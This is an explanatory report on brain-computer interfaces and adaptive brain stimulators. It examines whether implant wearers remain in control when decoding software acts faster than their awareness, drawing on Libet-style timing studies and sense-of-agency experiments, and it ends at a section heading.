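# Who is in control of a brain implant that is faster than its wearer?

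## What does a brain implant do, and which of its choices are made by software?

Surgeons place a brain implant in the brain, on its surface or inside one of its blood vessels, where it records electrical activity, delivers current, or does both. A brain-computer interface (BCI) records activity and turns it into commands for a device outside the brain, such as a cursor, a robotic arm or a synthetic voice. Most people who have one are paralysed by a spinal injury, a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. A deep brain stimulator sends electrical pulses into the brain, often to relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Newer stimulators also record brain activity and adjust their pulses in response, which engineers call closed-loop stimulation.

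The wearer, the person with the implant, does not operate either kind directly. Software sits between the brain and the output, and at several points it determines something that the wearer's signals leave open. A "choice" here means only that the output could have gone more than one way and a program determined which; it does not imply that the machine has a mind. Whether the wearer is still in control when such choices happen faster than a person can follow depends a good deal on where they occur, so it helps to trace one command, and then one pulse, from beginning to end.

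### From an attempted sentence to a spoken one

One of the most fully documented wearers is a man with ALS whom researchers call T15. In 2023 surgeons placed four 64-electrode arrays in the part of his motor cortex that controls the muscles of speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, up from about six when he typed with a head-operated mouse.

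When T15 tries to say a word, neurons near the electrodes fire and each electrode picks up a small changing voltage. The system samples this voltage 30,000 times a second. It counts a spike whenever the voltage crosses a threshold, set for each electrode at 4.5 times the usual size of that electrode's fluctuations. It also measures the signal's power in the frequency range where spikes show up. This produces 512 numbers, two per electrode, every 20 milliseconds. Setting the threshold is already a small choice, because it determines which voltage changes count as firing rather than noise.

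The numbers go to the decoder, the software that estimates what the wearer intends from recorded brain activity. Every 80 milliseconds, it gives a probability to each of 41 possibilities: the 39 speech sounds of American English, silence, and a "blank" that helps to line up the sequence. The speech decoder runs all the time, so software determines whether T15 is trying to speak as well as which sound he is trying to make. But he switches on the cursor decoder himself, by looking at a button on the screen.

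Estimates of single sounds are uncertain, so a language model, a program that has learned which words tend to follow which, turns them into the likeliest sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. Signal processing makes this running text lag his attempt to speak by an estimated 160 to 240 milliseconds. When he stops, the system processes the whole utterance again and a large language model scores the candidate sentences against one another, so the final sentence can differ from the running text. With the later of T15's two decoders, this second pass took a median of 1.8 seconds, nearly all of it spent on language modelling.

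At this step, the software completes the action as well as detecting it. This is usually called shared control, meaning that the output depends on both the wearer's decoded signals and software that predicts or corrects them. One side effect is that mistakes can come out as good English. For example, T15 rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct.

The next step is feedback. T15 reads the text, can correct it by gaze or cursor, and rates it. At the end of the sentence, a synthetic voice modelled on his voice before the illness can speak it. Of all his sentences, 53.3% were right at once, he corrected another 12.9%, and he left 26.1% as "mostly correct", presumably because correcting takes effort and a listener can often guess the rest. The standard was strict, so even a missing plural made a sentence wrong. When he copied sentences from a screen, the best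 decoder got more than 99% of the words right.

The system retrains the decoder in the background to keep up with slow drifts in the signals, and Card and colleagues used sentences that T15 had confirmed as correct to train later versions. Over months, he therefore has some influence on the program that estimates the sounds, though he has no say over any single estimate.

### From a brain rhythm to a pulse of current

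A conventional deep brain stimulator has thin wires in the brain and a battery under the skin of the chest, and it delivers the same pulses day and night unless someone changes the settings. An adaptive stimulator adjusts the current in response to brain activity. Its electrode records the summed activity of the cells around it, and the device measures how strong that activity is in the beta band, a rhythm of roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second that tends to grow stronger when the symptoms of Parkinson's disease do. Software then decides, without a command from anyone, when to raise or lower the current and by how much, within limits set by a clinic, and the device measures again.

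Responsive stimulators for epilepsy react to individual events instead of continuously adjusting the level of stimulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first one in 2013. The software decides whether a seizure is beginning by comparing the recorded activity with patterns that doctors have chosen as signs of one. When it finds a match, the device sends a short burst of current.

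Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), a blog post by a man with Parkinson's disease who had long championed the technology, shows what this division of labour can mean in practice. For some weeks his device often failed to pick up a strong enough beta signal and dropped the current to the lowest level allowed, which suited sleep. He moved more slowly, slurred his speech, froze more often and had a few falls. In adaptive mode he could not make the small adjustments that the older, continuous mode had allowed, so every change required an appointment. He eventually switched back to continuous stimulation.

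One wearer's account cannot show how common the problem is. The neurologist Alfonso Fasano also objects, in a note to the same post, that adaptive systems can do more than detect beta activity. The wearer in this account could decide whether the algorithm ran, but while it ran, the current followed a brain rhythm, and his wish for more current had no effect.

### Who wears these devices in late 2026

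In November 2025 the journalist Liam Drew reported that over two decades roughly 90 people had received a BCI to control assistive technology, and that no implanted BCI was approved for general clinical use. His feature for *Nature* also appeared in Scientific American as *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*. That changed on 13 March 2026, when China's regulator approved NEO, a coin-sized implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reported the first commercial implantation that July.

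NEO is a more modest device than T15's. Dhawan (2026) reports in *China’s First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance* that its eight sensors rest on the membrane around the brain. When the wearer thinks about moving a hand, the system decodes the signal and drives an air-powered glove that closes the fingers. Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant*, citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the device is intended for adults up to 60 who cannot grasp because of a neck injury, and that the trials before approval involved 36 operations.

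No BCI for long-term use is on sale in the United States. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that in November the FDA let Neuralink begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage test of safety and effectiveness on the way to approval. Doctors still cannot prescribe the device, according to TechRadar's *Neuralink's brain-computer interface chip is progressing to an FDA-approved trial*. Paradromics (2026) announced that its first long-term wearer received a speech implant in June under a research exemption. The FDA has cleared Precision Neuroscience's electrode array, but only for up to 30 days, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA clears Precision Neuroscience’s minimally invasive brain-computer interface implant*. Synchron, whose implant sits in a blood vessel, was closest to clinical use when Drew wrote. It has since stopped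 enrolling people in the trial of its second-generation device and blames a connecting cable, according to the Russian-language news report *Имплант для управления компьютером силой мысли не прошёл первые испытания* (2026).

The number of people who have worn a BCI depends on who is counted. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, cite one review that found 67 people in long-term trials up to 2023 and a broader one that found 214 patients. Neuralink had at least 13 volunteers when Drew made his count and now reports more than 30, which takes his total past a hundred. Some of these people have come to depend on the device. Xing and colleagues describe a woman in Utrecht who, for more than three years, could start a conversation only by using her implant. Her control of it eventually became unreliable, although nobody found a technical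 fault.

Self-adjusting stimulators are far more common than implants that wait for a command. The FDA approved the first adaptive system for Parkinson's disease in February 2025, according to Dagens' *The adaptive implant offering new hope for Parkinson’s patients*. Its maker, Medtronic (2026), says that more than 2,000 people had received the therapy by the following March. The company's stimulators of all kinds have served more than 200,000 people (Michael J. Fox Foundation and Medtronic, 2026). These are the manufacturer's numbers, but even if they are much too high, implants that act without a command would still be well ahead.

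Predictive AI, meaning software that supplies something the wearer's signals have not yet specified, is so far used mostly in trials. T15's language models are one example. Drew describes another, in which the chatbot Grok suggests and drafts replies for a Neuralink volunteer who cannot speak. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, from the University of Pittsburgh, reports work with four paralysed men on reducing a BCI's errors using the brain activity that precedes those errors. Epia Neuro, a start-up, plans to combine brain signals with data from external sensors "to predict and drive assistive actions" such as a grip. Its first demonstrations in people were still to come when Fierce Biotech's *Epia Neuro launches with BCI device to help stroke patients* appeared in April 2026. In People's Daily's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer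 interface for medical use*, Neuracle's product director describes NEO as decoding signals in real time and does not mention prediction. As its wearer describes it, the adaptive stimulator reacts to a rhythm it has just measured and does not forecast one.

### Control, and what is easily mistaken for it

This report distinguishes between four terms. Agency is the capacity to act for one's own reasons, and the exercise of that capacity. The sense of agency is the feeling of being the one who causes an action. A wearer controls an outcome to the extent that it depends on what the wearer wants and would differ if the wearer wanted otherwise. Autonomy requires more than control, because it means making and carrying out decisions that fit one's own values, beliefs and preferences.

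Suppose a man with an implant and a grasping glove has resolved to give up smoking. He sees a cigarette, wants it and tries to close his hand, and the glove closes because he tried. He has exercised agency and has control, since the glove would have stayed open if he had not wanted the cigarette. His autonomy is doubtful, because the act goes against his decision to quit. Now suppose a fault makes the glove close on a timer, and by coincidence it closes just as he tries. He will probably feel that he closed it, but it would have closed whether or not he tried, so he had the sense of agency without control. His attempt was still something he did for a reason.

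Control in this sense comes in degrees and is always over some particular thing. T15 has a good deal of control over the final sentence on his screen, but much less over each word as it first appears.

### What "faster" can mean

An implant can be faster than its wearer in three ways, and a device may have one of them without the others.

An experimental brain implant can act before its wearer is aware of deciding. Richard Andersen, who led a trial at the California Institute of Technology, told Drew that his system detected a paralysed woman's intention to play an on-screen piano hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously attempted it. It is harder to tell how much that detection reveals about her decision.

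An implant can also act before the wearer can stop it. The veto window is the time between the moment a wearer could notice a coming action and the moment it can no longer be stopped. A wrong word may reach T15's screen before he can do anything about it, but he can change it afterwards. The voice is harder to take back, but it comes only at the end of a sentence and only if he wants it. Adaptive stimulation has no such pause. The current changes without notice, and the wearer may learn of it only when his legs slow down. Stimulation this fast is already in routine medical use, and it need not involve a conscious decision, because the wearer was not about to make one.

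The remaining possibility is that an implant compares more options than its wearer can check. A language model does something slightly similar when it compares candidate sentences that T15 never sees, but he can still judge the one it selects because he knows what he was trying to say. A wearer could not do this with a cognitive implant, one that affects or carries out part of remembering, attending, evaluating or deciding, if it compared thousands of options and produced a decision, because the wearer would have no prior intention to check the decision against. Nobody has built such an implant. Grok's drafts for the Neuralink volunteer come closest, since the chatbot suggests what to say as well as how to spell it, but the chatbot is an addition to the implant, and a person can still read through a short draft.

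## Can an implant act before its wearer has decided?

Nancy Smith played the piano until a car crash in 2008 paralysed her from the neck down. She was the woman in Richard Andersen's trial whose implant detected an intention to play before she consciously attempted it. By imagining pressing the keys of an on-screen keyboard, she could again play simple tunes such as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". But she did not feel that she was the one playing. In an account that Scientific American reprinted, she described the keys as pressing themselves "without me thinking about it", and it seemed to her that the system knew the tune.

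In *Implicit mechanisms of intention* (Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), Andersen's team looked into Smith's experience. They had trained the system's algorithm to recognise single finger movements, and each movement it recognised pressed one key. The system had never learned a tune, so the order of the notes must have come from Smith. But if a key went down before she was aware of trying to press it, it is not obvious that she had decided to press it.

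### Libet's clock

The same puzzle came up for ordinary movements long before anyone had an implant like hers. In 1983 the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked volunteers to watch a spot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds and make a simple hand movement whenever they liked. After each movement, the volunteers said where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Meanwhile, electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow voltage change that appears before voluntary movements when researchers average many recordings.

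According to *Volition and the Brain*, a later reassessment of the experiment, the readiness potential began an average of 635 milliseconds before the movement, with a range of 225 to 1,200. The reported urge came only about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Since a cause cannot come after its effect, Libet's team concluded that the brain starts a voluntary movement before the person is aware of intending it. If that is right, there was nothing unusual about Smith's brain. Her implant acted on the early activity at once, whereas an arm would have moved after she became aware of her intention.

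An average over many recordings cannot show whether anyone could predict a particular movement. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) came closer to answering that question in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex Predicts Volition*. Their twelve volunteers had epilepsy, and surgeons had already placed electrodes deep in their brains to find where the seizures began. The volunteers did Libet's task with a key press while the researchers recorded from 1,019 neurons.

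In the medial frontal lobe, which faces the gap between the two halves of the brain, 17% of the neurons changed their firing in the last 400 milliseconds before the reported urge. Some had started to change more than a second before it. The team then trained a program to tell this activity from activity earlier in the trial. Using 256 neurons from the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, the program was right more than 80% of the time 700 milliseconds before the reported urge.

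No implant could have done quite this well, because the 256 neurons were in different patients and the researchers combined the recordings afterwards. With 37 neurons recorded together in one patient, accuracy was 73% at 500 milliseconds before the urge. Every trial also ended with a key press, so although the experiment shows that this kind of activity usually comes before a press, it provides much less evidence about how often similar activity occurs without one.

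### Is the early activity a decision at all?

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that most of the build-up is noise. They modelled the choice of when to move as a running total that changes a little at each moment:

change in total = (push − leak × total) × time step + random noise

The push is a weak, steady pressure that comes from having agreed to move at some point soon. The leak drains the total as it grows, and the noise represents ordinary fluctuations in brain activity. A movement begins when the total reaches a threshold. The push brings the total close to the threshold, so when it crosses depends largely on the noise.

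Noise can produce a smooth rise because of how researchers calculate the readiness potential. They take only the stretches of recording that ended in a movement, line them up at the moment of moving, and average them. Because the fluctuations are slow, a total that has just reached the threshold was probably fairly high shortly before and somewhat lower before that. The average therefore climbs gradually, even though nothing in any single trial started at the point where the climb appears to start.

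Schurger and colleagues set the model to match how long their volunteers waited before moving, and with the same settings it closely reproduced the shape of the early readiness potential. They also interrupted the volunteers with clicks at random times and told them to press a button as soon as they heard one. Before the fastest responses, the voltage was already drifting in the direction of a readiness potential when the click came, though the volunteers could not have been preparing for a click they could not predict. On this account, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds beforehand, roughly when people report the urge, and Schurger and colleagues call Libet's conclusion "unfounded".

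They also say they have shown only that the readiness potential could be noise, not that it is. A later study by Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, gives some reason to doubt that it is. Volunteers waited for a target on a screen. In some blocks they could skip ahead when they chose, and in others they skipped when told to. Brain recordings became more alike from one trial to the next before the self-chosen skips, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. The noise model could reproduce this only with the extra assumption that the noise decreased beforehand. *Probing for intentions* describes the meaning of the readiness potential as still contested.

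If Schurger and colleagues are even partly right, an implant that acts on the slow build-up will sometimes move a device when the wearer has made no decision to move, conscious or unconscious. They point out that the fluctuations must often come near the threshold without crossing it, so a BCI that monitors them continuously will give false alarms.

### What Smith's brain was doing

Aflalo and colleagues studied Smith and a man who, like her, had an injury high in the spinal cord. Each had two 96-electrode arrays in the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the head involved in planning movements. Each trial began with a cue to either shrug a shoulder, which they could still do, or try to squeeze a hand, which they could not. They then waited for at least one turn of a Libet clock, moved or tried to move when they liked, and reported when they had felt the urge.

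Firing rose steeply hundreds of milliseconds before the reported urge, much as it had in the earlier experiments. Its timing matched the start of muscle activity better than it matched the urge, so these neurons probably have more to do with producing a movement than with awareness of it. The researchers also found that a pattern specific to the movement had appeared as soon as the cue did, several seconds before the steep rise, which was the last stage of this activity.

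To test whether the cue alone was enough to trigger this planning activity, the researchers let Smith sit out any trial if she decided before a beep that came 1.5 seconds ahead of the cue. She missed that deadline once in 286 trials and chose to perform 65.2% of them. The cue triggered the activity when she had chosen to take part, but when she had chosen to sit out, the activity either didn't appear or quickly died away. The planning activity that came before her urge therefore depended on a decision she had already made and knew about.

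The researchers acknowledge a weakness in their evidence. Smith's recorded brain activity before the cue gave no sign of which way she had chosen, so they have only her word for when she decided. They suspect that the part of the brain they recorded from handles movements and not more abstract choices.

In a third experiment, Smith chose when to move and whether to shrug, move her thumb or move her index finger. The researchers asked her to keep the sequence unpredictable, to move as soon as she had decided and to say a word as she made each movement. Activity specific to a movement rose sharply about a second before it. However, the researchers could identify her next movement better than chance from around the time she was making the current one. Half of the gaps between movements were longer than 1.9 seconds, so in those cases the next movement was detectable about two seconds or more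 in advance.

Aflalo and colleagues interpret this result as planning outside awareness. It is the most striking result in the paper, but it is less secure than the others because Smith did not report the timing of her urges in this experiment, and she may sometimes have known what she would do next despite the instructions.

### Why one decoder fired early and another did not

Early planning activity affects a wearer only if the decoder acts on it. Aflalo and colleagues ran their recordings through two decoders to see what each would have done.

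The simpler decoder starts with examples of brain activity during rest and during each movement. It takes half a second of new activity at a time and assigns it to the closest pattern, after allowing for how much the firing normally varies. It has no examples of planning, which is neither rest nor movement. After the cue, activity jumped towards the movement pattern, then stayed about halfway to the dividing line until the final rise. On some trials, ordinary variation carried it over the line, and the decoder output a shrug before the person had felt any urge to make one.

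The alternative, a hidden Markov model, has extra categories for stages such as planning, so it need not treat planning as either rest or movement. It also considers what came just before. For each half-second, it multiplies how well the activity fits a category by how likely that category is to follow the previous one.

Some made-up numbers show why this helps. Suppose Smith is planning a shrug, and the latest half-second fits "moving" better than "planning" by three to two. The simple decoder has no planning category, so it triggers the device. Now suppose a person who is planning has a one-in-five chance of starting to move in the next half-second and a four-in-five chance of continuing to plan. Multiplying the fit by these odds gives moving a score of 3 × 1 = 3 and planning a score of 2 × 4 = 8, so the device stays still. When she does start to move, the fit might change to ten to one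 in favor of moving. Moving then scores 10 and planning 4, so the device moves.

The hidden Markov model's output lined up with when people said they had felt the urge. Both decoders used the same brain activity, so the untimely shrugs resulted partly from an engineering choice. Aflalo and colleagues therefore describe the relative timing of brain signals, intention and movement as something designers can choose.

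However, they tested this on recorded data, not while anyone was using the device. The model also learned its probabilities from an experiment with a fixed order of cue, clock and movement, which daily life does not have. A wearer would not always want the implant to wait for a conscious urge, either. People who type or play an instrument well do not attend to each finger, and Aflalo and colleagues note that an implant for such skills would have to decode signals outside awareness.

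### A different answer from the motor cortex

Most implanted BCIs record from the motor cortex, the last stage in the brain before a command goes to the muscles. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex coincide with the subjective*, studied a 27-year-old man who had used his BCI for more than five years. It recorded from 96 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex. When the decoder detected that he was trying to close his hand, a stimulator activated his forearm muscles and his own hand squeezed a ball. A tone followed 300 milliseconds later.

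Over 12 sessions he used a clock to report when he had intended to move, when he had moved or when he had heard the tone. The researchers also used these reports to measure intentional binding, a tendency to judge an intended act and its result as closer together in time than they were. They could also remove one step in the sequence, for example by leaving the stimulator off when he tried to move.

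In those trials without movement, average firing began to rise 14 milliseconds after the intention he reported. To test the precision of this timing, the researchers shifted his reported times at random and found that the result held for shifts of up to about 120 milliseconds. Within that margin, the firing and the felt intention coincided, whereas Fried and colleagues had found that frontal neurons changed their firing a second or more before the urge.

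The recording site may explain the difference. Electrodes in the frontal and parietal cortex pick up plans that may not be carried out for some time, while electrodes in the motor cortex pick up something closer to the command to move. Aflalo and colleagues cite experiments in which monkeys' motor areas used different combinations of neurons for planning and for moving. A decoder trained on movement would mostly miss planning in those areas. In the posterior parietal cortex, neural activity during planning and moving is more alike, which would explain why the simple decoder confused them.

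Even in the motor cortex, the answer depends on what is measured, because the combinations of neurons that the decoder uses can change before the average firing does. The decoder's output began to differ between trials where the man meant to move and trials where he did not about 1,100 milliseconds before his hand moved, while he reported the intention only about 600 milliseconds before. An implant in the motor cortex could therefore also act before its wearer reports an intention, if its designers set the threshold low enough. His implant had a higher threshold, and his hand moved well after the time he gave for his intention.

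### How far to trust the clock

A more serious problem is that the man reported events as earlier than they were. On average, he placed his hand movements 455 milliseconds before they happened and the tones 512 milliseconds before. These errors are about four times the 120-millisecond margin. If he misplaced his intentions by as much, he became aware of them about half a second later than he said, and the firing came first after all. Noel and colleagues suggest that the error could come from his injury, years of using a BCI or the delay before he answered.

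Other people's clock reports are also open to doubt. *Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness* found that changing the clock's settings shifts the times people report. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* concludes that such reports are imprecise at best, and that at worst people cannot observe their own intentions and instead reconstruct them from what they perceived during and after the movement. Such reconstruction would be a particular problem for BCIs, because the wearer also perceives the device's output. Seeing a piano key go down early might change when Smith remembered trying to press it, or whether she remembered trying at all.

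The samples are also tiny. Smith was the only participant in the opt-out and free-choice experiments, and the motor cortex result comes from one man. The two studies also differed in equipment, movements, and participants' injuries and training. The recording site plausibly matters, but these studies cannot show how much of the difference in timing it explains.

### From "before awareness" to "without a decision"

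Even if the clock is right and Smith's piano keys went down before she felt any urge to press them, she may already have decided to press them. The timing would show that she had not decided only if the urge was the decision, and the opt-out experiment suggests that it was not. She made the important decision earlier, when she chose to take part, and the activity before the urge was a consequence of that decision.

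Schurger and colleagues describe someone reading a newspaper who puts a cup of coffee within reach and sooner or later picks it up. The person cannot say why they reached for it at that moment and not half a second later, but it would be strange to conclude that they never decided to drink the coffee.

Smith had likewise decided to play and knew what she wanted to play. The opt-out results suggest that if she had wanted to sit quietly, the decoder would have had little planning activity to act on. She therefore controlled whether the tune was played, but had rather less control over when each note sounded. Aflalo and colleagues speculate that early planning may explain why the notes seemed to play themselves, but they don't report measuring when she became aware of each note. On this evidence, an implant can act before its wearer has decided to move at that moment, but nobody has shown one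 carrying out a plan before its wearer had decided to do the thing at all.

However, people can change their minds after the earlier decision. Aflalo and colleagues suggest that early parietal activity may help a person cancel a movement that no longer suits the situation. A decoder that acts on a plan immediately leaves no time to cancel it first, so whether the wearer can still stop the action depends on the device's design. The opt-out experiment did not test this, because Smith always made her choice before a plan had formed.

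False alarms are different because the wearer was not going to move. But an observer could not tell a false alarm from a movement that came slightly too soon, because once the key has gone down, nobody can find out whether Smith would have pressed it. The problem may grow as implants spread beyond the motor cortex. Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, told Scientific American that BCI developers all hope "to go back further in time in the brain".

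The free-choice experiment raises a harder question about what a general decision covers. Smith had agreed to make some movements, but that did not determine whether she would move her thumb or her finger next. Aflalo and colleagues still regard the early activity as an expression of her will to do the task. That seems fair when it doesn't matter which finger moves.

But most of these experiments leave out people's reasons for acting. *Action fluency and conscious intention* lists several features that can make an action voluntary, including being spontaneous and being done for a goal or a reason, and notes that most studies look at only one. In Libet's task, people move spontaneously but have no reason to choose one moment over another. In a conversation, however, what a person says matters, and they may think of a reason to say something else. If an implant sent the first reply that formed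 in the wearer's brain, the wearer's agreement to talk would not show that they had decided to give that reply.

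## Does feeling in control show that the wearer is in control?

Asking wearers whether they control their implants can produce misleading answers. Nancy Smith decided which tune to play, but the keys seemed to press themselves, so she had more control than she felt. The opposite error matters more for safety, because a wearer who feels in control of something the software is doing has no reason to stop it. Researchers have produced both errors in the laboratory.

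### Where the feeling comes from

One explanation of the sense of agency is the comparator model. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts how the movement will look and feel. If signals from the eyes, skin and joints match the prediction, the person feels that they made the movement, and if not, the movement feels less like their own.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued instead that people work out afterwards whether they caused something. They conclude that they caused it if they thought of it just beforehand, the result fit the thought, and nothing else seemed to have caused it. On this account, someone could feel responsible for a movement without having sent any command.

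Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, reject the choice between internal signals and outside circumstances, because experiments have found that both affect the feeling of control. They favour the view that the brain combines these cues and gives more weight to the reliable ones. In the simplest version, a cue's weight is inversely proportional to the variance of its errors. Someone who moves a hand can usually both feel and see it move, but someone who moves a cursor by imagining a movement can only see the cursor move.

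On either account, the brain bases the feeling of control on what happened. Control also depends on what would have happened if the person had wanted something else, and no sensation carries that information. The feeling is therefore good evidence of control only when the result would be unlikely to match the person's wish without it. But software that predicts its wearer well can match the wish without responding to it.

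People can feel in control of a movement that doesn't closely match the one they intended. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Farrer and colleagues in which people moved a cursor with a joystick while a program bent the cursor's path. The participants attributed the movement to someone else only when the path was off by more than 50 degrees.

### Asking people, and timing them

Many studies measure the sense of agency by asking people after each movement whether they felt in control, or how much. The answers depend on how people interpret the question and what they believe about the machine. To avoid this problem, some researchers instead ask people to judge the time between a movement and its result. The gap seems shorter when the movement was intended, an effect called intentional binding. After an involuntary movement, people judge the gap as longer than it was.

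Researchers disagree about whether binding has much to do with intention, since people may perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to compare closely matched events with and without a voluntary act, and found that binding was equally strong in both cases.

The clock reports of the man with the motor cortex implant give another reason for caution. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) re-examines them. When he started a movement himself, he judged that it happened a median of 498 milliseconds earlier than it did. But when the stimulator moved his hand at random while he rested, his judgments were still 384 milliseconds too early, so most of the shift occurred without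 any intention to move. Bertoni and colleagues treat the difference as a sign of agency, but they say the measure needs more validation.

In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) measured the sense of agency in people without implants, using both ratings and timing. In their first experiment, 27 people pressed a key with a finger and estimated how long it took for a tone to follow. They then did the same with a robotic hand, which moved when a decoder using scalp electrodes detected that they were imagining a movement. On average, the estimates were about the same for both hands. Caspar and colleagues conclude that people can feel agency over a movement without any sensation from their muscles.

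The average combines differences in opposite directions. Estimates were 80 milliseconds longer for the robotic hand than for the person's own at the shortest gap, a tenth of a second, but 83 milliseconds shorter at the longest gap. This pattern would also appear if people were less sure with the robotic hand and guessed closer to the middle. Caspar and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no trials in which the robotic hand moved by itself, so nobody knows whether that would have changed the estimates.

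The ratings are more informative, because people whose decoders had done better in training felt more in control, although nobody had told them their scores. Caspar and colleagues suggest that the sense of agency over a BCI may therefore not be an illusion. That seems fair for the group as a whole, but one person's rating is a poor guide to how well that person's decoder works. Decoder accuracy accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in felt control, and about a tenth in a second experiment with 30 new people, whose decoders were right about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

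### When the hand does the opposite

In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) deliberately reversed some of a wearer's commands. Their participant was the same man with the motor cortex implant. On each trial he heard which of four movements to attempt, such as opening or closing his hand. Once the decoder had detected the attempt, the system produced either that movement or its opposite.

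A screen hid his hand and showed a life-size virtual hand in the same place, so the researchers could make what he saw differ from what he felt. He had lost most of the sensation in his hand but could still tell which movement the stimulator was producing. He then said whether he had generated the movement.

| Virtual hand on the screen | His own hand | Trials on which he said yes |
|---|---|---|
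| Obeyed | Did not move | 93.8% |
| Did the opposite | Did not move | 5.2% |
| Did not move | Obeyed | 97.5% |
| Did not move | Did the opposite | 8.8% |
| Obeyed | Obeyed | 100% |
| Did the opposite | Did the opposite | 7.6% |
| Did the opposite | Obeyed | 68.9% |
| Obeyed | Did the opposite | 52.2% |

When only one hand moved, or both did the same thing, he was a good judge of whether he was in control. With the virtual hand alone, he was 18 times as likely to say yes when it did what he was attempting as when it did the opposite. But when the two hands moved differently, he was only 1.3 times as likely to say yes when his own hand had done what he was attempting as when it had not. In those cases, he said yes to more than half of the movements in which his own hand did the opposite of what he was attempting, and no to nearly a third of those in which it did what he was attempting.

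The question did not specify which hand, so some of his answers may have been about the virtual one. He was also the only participant and an unusually experienced user. His answers do fit the idea of weighted cues, since what he felt affected them somewhat more than what he saw.

When people have no movement to feel, they depend more on what they see. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015), 15 people without implants steered a cursor by imagining that they were clenching one hand or the other. The program sometimes delayed the cursor by up to 3.75 seconds, and in one experiment it sometimes reversed the direction. People generally felt less in control the further the cursor departed from their decoded brain activity. But when their decoded activity pointed the wrong way and a reversal happened to correct it, they could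 feel strongly in control, even though the cursor was no longer following the decoder.

Serino and colleagues also found that the stimulator's movements changed the signals in the man's motor cortex. Before his hand moved, the activity reflected the movement he intended. In the 600 milliseconds after his hand started moving, the activity resembled the movement the stimulator was producing. If he tried to open his hand and the system closed it, the decoder's evidence for "open" weakened and its evidence for "close" grew. An engineer who looked only at the later recording might conclude that he had wanted to close his hand.

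### A hand that closes on a timer

The man's answers varied even when the feedback was the same. Bertoni and colleagues looked for a reason in his brain activity before the movement, using 210 trials in which the virtual hand and his own hand did not match. They found a rhythm of about eight cycles a second in his motor cortex. His yes-or-no answers were related to where this rhythm was in its cycle about 250 milliseconds before his hand moved. They detected no relation between his answers and the strength of the rhythm or the average firing of the neurons.

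This result is a correlation, and nobody has shown that changing the rhythm changes the feeling. But it suggests that the feeling depends partly on the state of the brain before any feedback arrives. If so, two movements that follow the wearer's command equally well could feel different.

Bertoni and colleagues looked for a similar rhythm in other people. They fitted 30 healthy volunteers with scalp electrodes and trained them to close a virtual hand by imagining that they were squeezing their own. In a third of the trials that followed, the decoder controlled the hand. In the rest, the volunteers started imagining on a cue and the hand closed between 3 and 5.5 seconds later, regardless of their brain activity. The deception was possible because even the working decoder was slow and its timing was hard to predict.

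The volunteers rated, from 1 to 9, how far they had generated the movement. Their ratings averaged 5.57 when they had control and 5.75 when they did not. The researchers had told them to treat 5 as the middle and to use the whole scale, so the averages do not show how strong the feeling was. But both kinds of trial came in the same session, so if the volunteers had noticed a difference in control, their ratings should have differed. When the researchers explained the deception afterwards, none of the volunteers said they had been aware of it. The situation imagined with the glove that closes on a timer has therefore occurred in a real experiment.

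Other BCI studies support this. In *Embodied neurofeedback with an anthropomorphic robotic hand*, people felt more agency when the hand's movements matched their own efforts than when they conflicted, but the advantage over sham feedback was too small to be statistically reliable. *Mine Works Better*, a paper on BCIs in virtual reality, describes earlier work in which flattering feedback improved the performance of people who had been doing badly but worsened the performance of those who had been doing well. Feedback that overstates success can therefore reduce a person's actual control as well as hide the lack of it.

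### How far ahead a machine can act

In *Preemptive Action* (2019), Shunichi Kasahara, Jun Nishida and Pedro Lopes tested how early a machine can move someone while the movement still feels like that person's own. Their device stimulates muscles through the skin and has no connection to the brain. People had to tap as soon as they saw a signal, and the device moved them before they would have moved themselves. When the stimulation came 160 milliseconds after the signal, they tapped about 80 milliseconds faster than usual but still tended to feel that they had started the movement. With earlier stimulation, they felt much less agency.

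In a 2021 follow-up, Kasahara, Lopes and others timed the current only 40 milliseconds ahead of each person's normal reaction time. After training this way, people reacted about 8 milliseconds faster even without the device. They did not improve after training in which the current came at the same moment as the signal.

These tasks had only one correct response, and everyone had agreed to make it, so the machine only did slightly early what the person was about to do anyway. The experiments don't show that people would also feel they had made a tap they would have held back. Even so, they may help explain Smith's experience, since her implant was ahead of her by hundreds of milliseconds. An implant only 80 milliseconds ahead might have felt quite natural, although a lead over someone's reaction time is not the same as a lead over their awareness.

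### When current produces the wish

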